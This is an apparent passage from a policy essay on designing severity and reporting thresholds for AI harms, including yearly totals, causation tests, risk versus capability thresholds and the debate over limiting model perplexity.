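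Anyone dividing one budget between blackouts and companion apps has to judge how their harms compare, and a common unit makes that judgement explicit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death caused, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would suit AI badly, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance and the method puts no price on a loss of self-government. A ranking is therefore more useful if the assessor repeats it at several conversion rates and lists the unpriced harms beside it.

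A profile avoids conversion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may accept very different levels of risk depending on whether they measure lives lost or quality of life, and a profile can show both. But as Gomez and colleagues found in their test cases, no rule determines whether several moderate harms amount to a severe one. A company can also emphasise whichever measure looks best. A profile works better for deciding whether to release a model, when a board or regulator has time to weigh the harms and explain its decision, than for a report due within 72 hours.

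A severity threshold can be applied faster if an event only has to meet one of several criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cites the catastrophic level in the UK's National Risk Register. An event reaches that level if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Officials who know that more than 1,000 people have died can therefore act before anyone has estimated the economic damage.

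A trigger can be a type of event rather than an amount of harm. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon. A casualty trigger would depend on information from both the developer, which can see the conversation, and a hospital, which can see any later deaths.

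Triggers leave gaps between them. A data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both the casualty and the property thresholds in California's law. Adding triggers closes such gaps but produces more false alarms. If a trivial incident has a 2% chance of setting off each of ten independent triggers, it has an 18% chance of setting off at least one. That rate may be acceptable when a trigger only requires a short report, but not when it halts development.

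### The parts of a threshold

Whichever design they choose, drafters have to settle six details. The table gives an invented reporting rule as an example.

| Part | Question | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which harms count? | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Number | How much harm is enough? | More than 50 people in one incident, or more than 500 in total |
| Window | Over what period? | Any 12 consecutive months for the total |
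| Aggregation | Which incidents belong together? | Those with the same root cause |
| Causal test | How much must AI have contributed? | It made the harm more likely or more serious |
| Reversibility | Does permanent harm count differently? | Report at once if nobody can contain the harm |

Regulators often set thresholds by copying one another. Koessler and colleagues found that many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But the accepted likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Copying therefore gives AI regulators little guidance on the largest disasters.

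The right number also depends on how many risks it covers. US regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. An AI regulator who split one risk into 24 categories and gave each the limit meant for the whole could allow 24 times as much risk.

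Shorter windows need stricter limits because they cover less of the total risk. A 1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 9.6% chance over a decade. Drafters must also say when the window starts. If a fault kills 300 people in December and 300 in January, it doesn't pass a threshold of 500 deaths in a calendar year, but it does pass a threshold of 500 deaths in any 12 consecutive months.

Causation in law usually starts with the "but-for" test, which here means determining whether the harm would have happened without the model. Gomez and colleagues found that, for psychological harm, nobody could determine this about a single conversation. Assessors also need to decide what "without the model" means. Comparing each new model with those already available can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", where increases that look small add up. Fifteen releases that each raise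 the risk by 5% would together double it. Using a baseline fixed in a particular year prevents this, but the Forum warns that it could disadvantage a careful company whose rivals ignore the baseline.

A harm can be reversible in some ways but not others. Gomez and colleagues ask separately whether people can contain the harm, regain control, repair the technology and restore society to its earlier state. If thieves copy a model's weights, the company may secure its servers within a day but never recover the copies. If a fabricated video changes an election result, deleting the video doesn't reverse the result.

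### What a yearly total would catch, and what it would cost

One of the five invented scenarios is a slow harm that kills 10,000 people a year but never more than five at once. A rule that considers only single incidents would never apply to it, but the invented rule's running total would pass 500 deaths in less than three weeks. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires firms to add together technology incidents that share a root cause.

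The yearly total works only if somebody can see all the deaths. If 25 developers' models each cause 400 of the 10,000 deaths, no developer passes 500. A regulator would have to add up deaths across companies, so every company would have to report small incidents too. How a root cause is defined matters just as much. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a technical flaw, a model capability or a context of use. A narrow definition could split the deaths into dozens of small groups, and a broad one could combine incidents that have little in common.

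Reporting the slow harm would take a lot of work because it involves at least 2,000 fatal incidents a year. If investigators had to check 100 suspected cases to find each real one, they would have to read 200,000 files a year, which would occupy about 100 full-time staff at an hour per file.

Attribution is harder, because many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice are already ill. Suppose ten million people do so in a year, and doctors would normally expect 80,000 of them to die, but 81,000 do. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 280, so the extra 1,000 deaths are probably not chance. But nobody can tell which deaths were the extra ones. The chatbot might not be responsible for any of them, since the same excess would appear if its users had already been 1.25% more likely to die than doctors assumed. Evidence like this can justify an investigation, but it is a weak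 basis for fining a particular company.

A yearly total also works poorly for harms that never stop, because officials may start to ignore an alarm that goes off every year. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring these harms the way banks monitor fraud, by measuring the normal level, setting a tolerance and escalating when losses exceed it. AI companies would first need to agree on what to count. OpenAI's figure for users with mental health risk factors can't be combined with Anthropic's figure for conversations that could disempower users. Both figures also come from occasional studies, not continuous monitoring.

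A tolerance can miss a harm that was already severe when monitoring began. If 10,000 people a year are already dying at that point, 10,000 becomes the normal level and doesn't trigger a response. A regulator could use the yearly total to identify a harm, and a tolerance to decide when a known harm needs another urgent response.

### Should risk or capability decide a release?

A company has to decide whether to release a model before any harm has happened. It can measure the computing power used in training, test the model's capabilities or estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues explain that computing power is the easiest to measure but the least closely related to harm, while risk is the most relevant but the hardest to estimate. They recommend using computing power to select models for closer examination and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards. They also recommend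 using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

The case for including risk thresholds is that a capability threshold has to be justified by an estimate of risk. A rule might require safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but whether that is too late depends on how many people might die and how likely those deaths are. A risk threshold also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that lists today's safeguards could soon be out of date.

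Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to rest on risk thresholds alone, because risk estimates can be very uncertain. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. If 50 people a year would try, each can have at most a 2-in-a-million chance of success. But if the number could be anywhere from 5 to 500, the acceptable chance for each ranges from 20 in a million to 0.2 in a million. The regulator then has to choose a capability threshold within that hundredfold range, with help from expert judgement and safe design principles.

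Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts estimate the probability of each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release. This helps only if the experts are independent. If five experts each understate their stage's probability by 20%, the combined probability will be 67% too low, which is probably a larger distortion than one expert would risk.

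Two limits can be more practical than one. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that passes a limit could also notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

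### Thresholds for intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues focus on the upper limit. Their definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or society's values, whether from one event or from small harms that compound. They hold that no benefit can justify accepting such risks. Koessler and colleagues would let larger benefits justify a less strict limit. Both groups accept trade-offs for risks below the upper limit, but they disagree about whether benefits should affect where that limit is set.

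Because good data are scarce, Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with a margin of safety. They think a developer should act when a model substantially increases a danger, before the increase becomes severe. For a model whose weights will be public, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often get around them.

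The margin should cover measurement error too. Suppose the limit is a 10-point improvement in novices' scores on a test of weapons knowledge. In a small trial, the model raises scores by 8 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if it uses the upper end. Raman and colleagues would respond to that overlap with a larger trial, which might narrow the interval to between 6.5 and 9.5, so that the model passes even at the upper end. Using the upper end therefore gives developers a reason to test carefully. Raman and colleagues also warn against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, since that would punish companies for measuring well.

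Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds that are less exact than this method. For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. For jobs, a system crosses it if it could displace enough workers to leave large groups impoverished and unable to subsist. Their examples of more precise wording still leave the percentages as x, y and z. They want different evaluators to reach the same verdict on a model, but that is unlikely until somebody fills in those numbers. They don't think industry should set the numbers alone, and cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

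### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on perplexity, which developers can already calculate. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If a model gives the four words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 8 × 2 × 8, which is 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

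Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to commit to not passing common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

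Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called perplexity an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and stressed that it leaves out part of a model's training. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would probably have allowed o3.

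A developer could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter "Z". Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8.0 and the rules forbid anything below 8.2. Its developer makes it treat one word in every thousand as almost impossible by dividing that word's probability by 10²². The perplexity rises to about 8.4, so the model now complies, though it is nearly as useful as before.

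Companies could also obey the limit honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Pachocki already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, so he proposed using other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity limits would do some good as part of a wider set of rules. They also think these limits are harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because a limit at least involves a concrete number.

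Perplexity measures a model's capability rather than the harm it causes. If two companies release identical models, one with strong safeguards and the other with none, the models have the same perplexity but may cause very different numbers of deaths. A perplexity limit therefore can't replace a severity threshold, but it could help identify models that need closer examination, much as computing power does in Koessler and colleagues' scheme.

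### Is it worth asking whether the label applies?

Bocchi and colleagues argue that calling the present crisis a "sixth mass extinction" is now more likely to mislead than to inform. The label "mass extinction" encouraged researchers to look for one cause behind all such events, first changes in sea level, then impacts from space and more recently volcanoes, although no two of the events were identical. Bocchi and her colleagues also worry that alarming language may lead to apathy or distrust, but leave that question to future research. They would rather ask what people can learn about the present crisis from the whole geological record, including crises that weren't mass extinctions.

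The label "catastrophic" AI risk covers both an engineered pandemic and a failure of automated trading, which need different precautions. After an incident with 49 casualties, lawyers might spend months arguing over whether two more injuries were serious enough to count, when it would be more useful to find out whether other systems have the same fault.

But a law needs a threshold. A company with 72 hours to file a report must know which incidents count, and a court can't fairly punish it for missing a deadline that depends on an undefined word. Scientists can leave open whether a mass extinction is under way, as Bocchi and colleagues do, but a regulator has to decide whether a duty applies. Raup's point that extinctions form a continuum doesn't rule out a legal threshold, which need not mark a natural boundary.

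Legislators could avoid some of the confusion by naming a threshold after the duty it triggers, such as a "reportable incident", instead of using the word "catastrophe". DORA's thresholds for financial firms include disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues consider these limits measurable and suited to how firms operate, and an incident can reach them while falling far short of a catastrophe.
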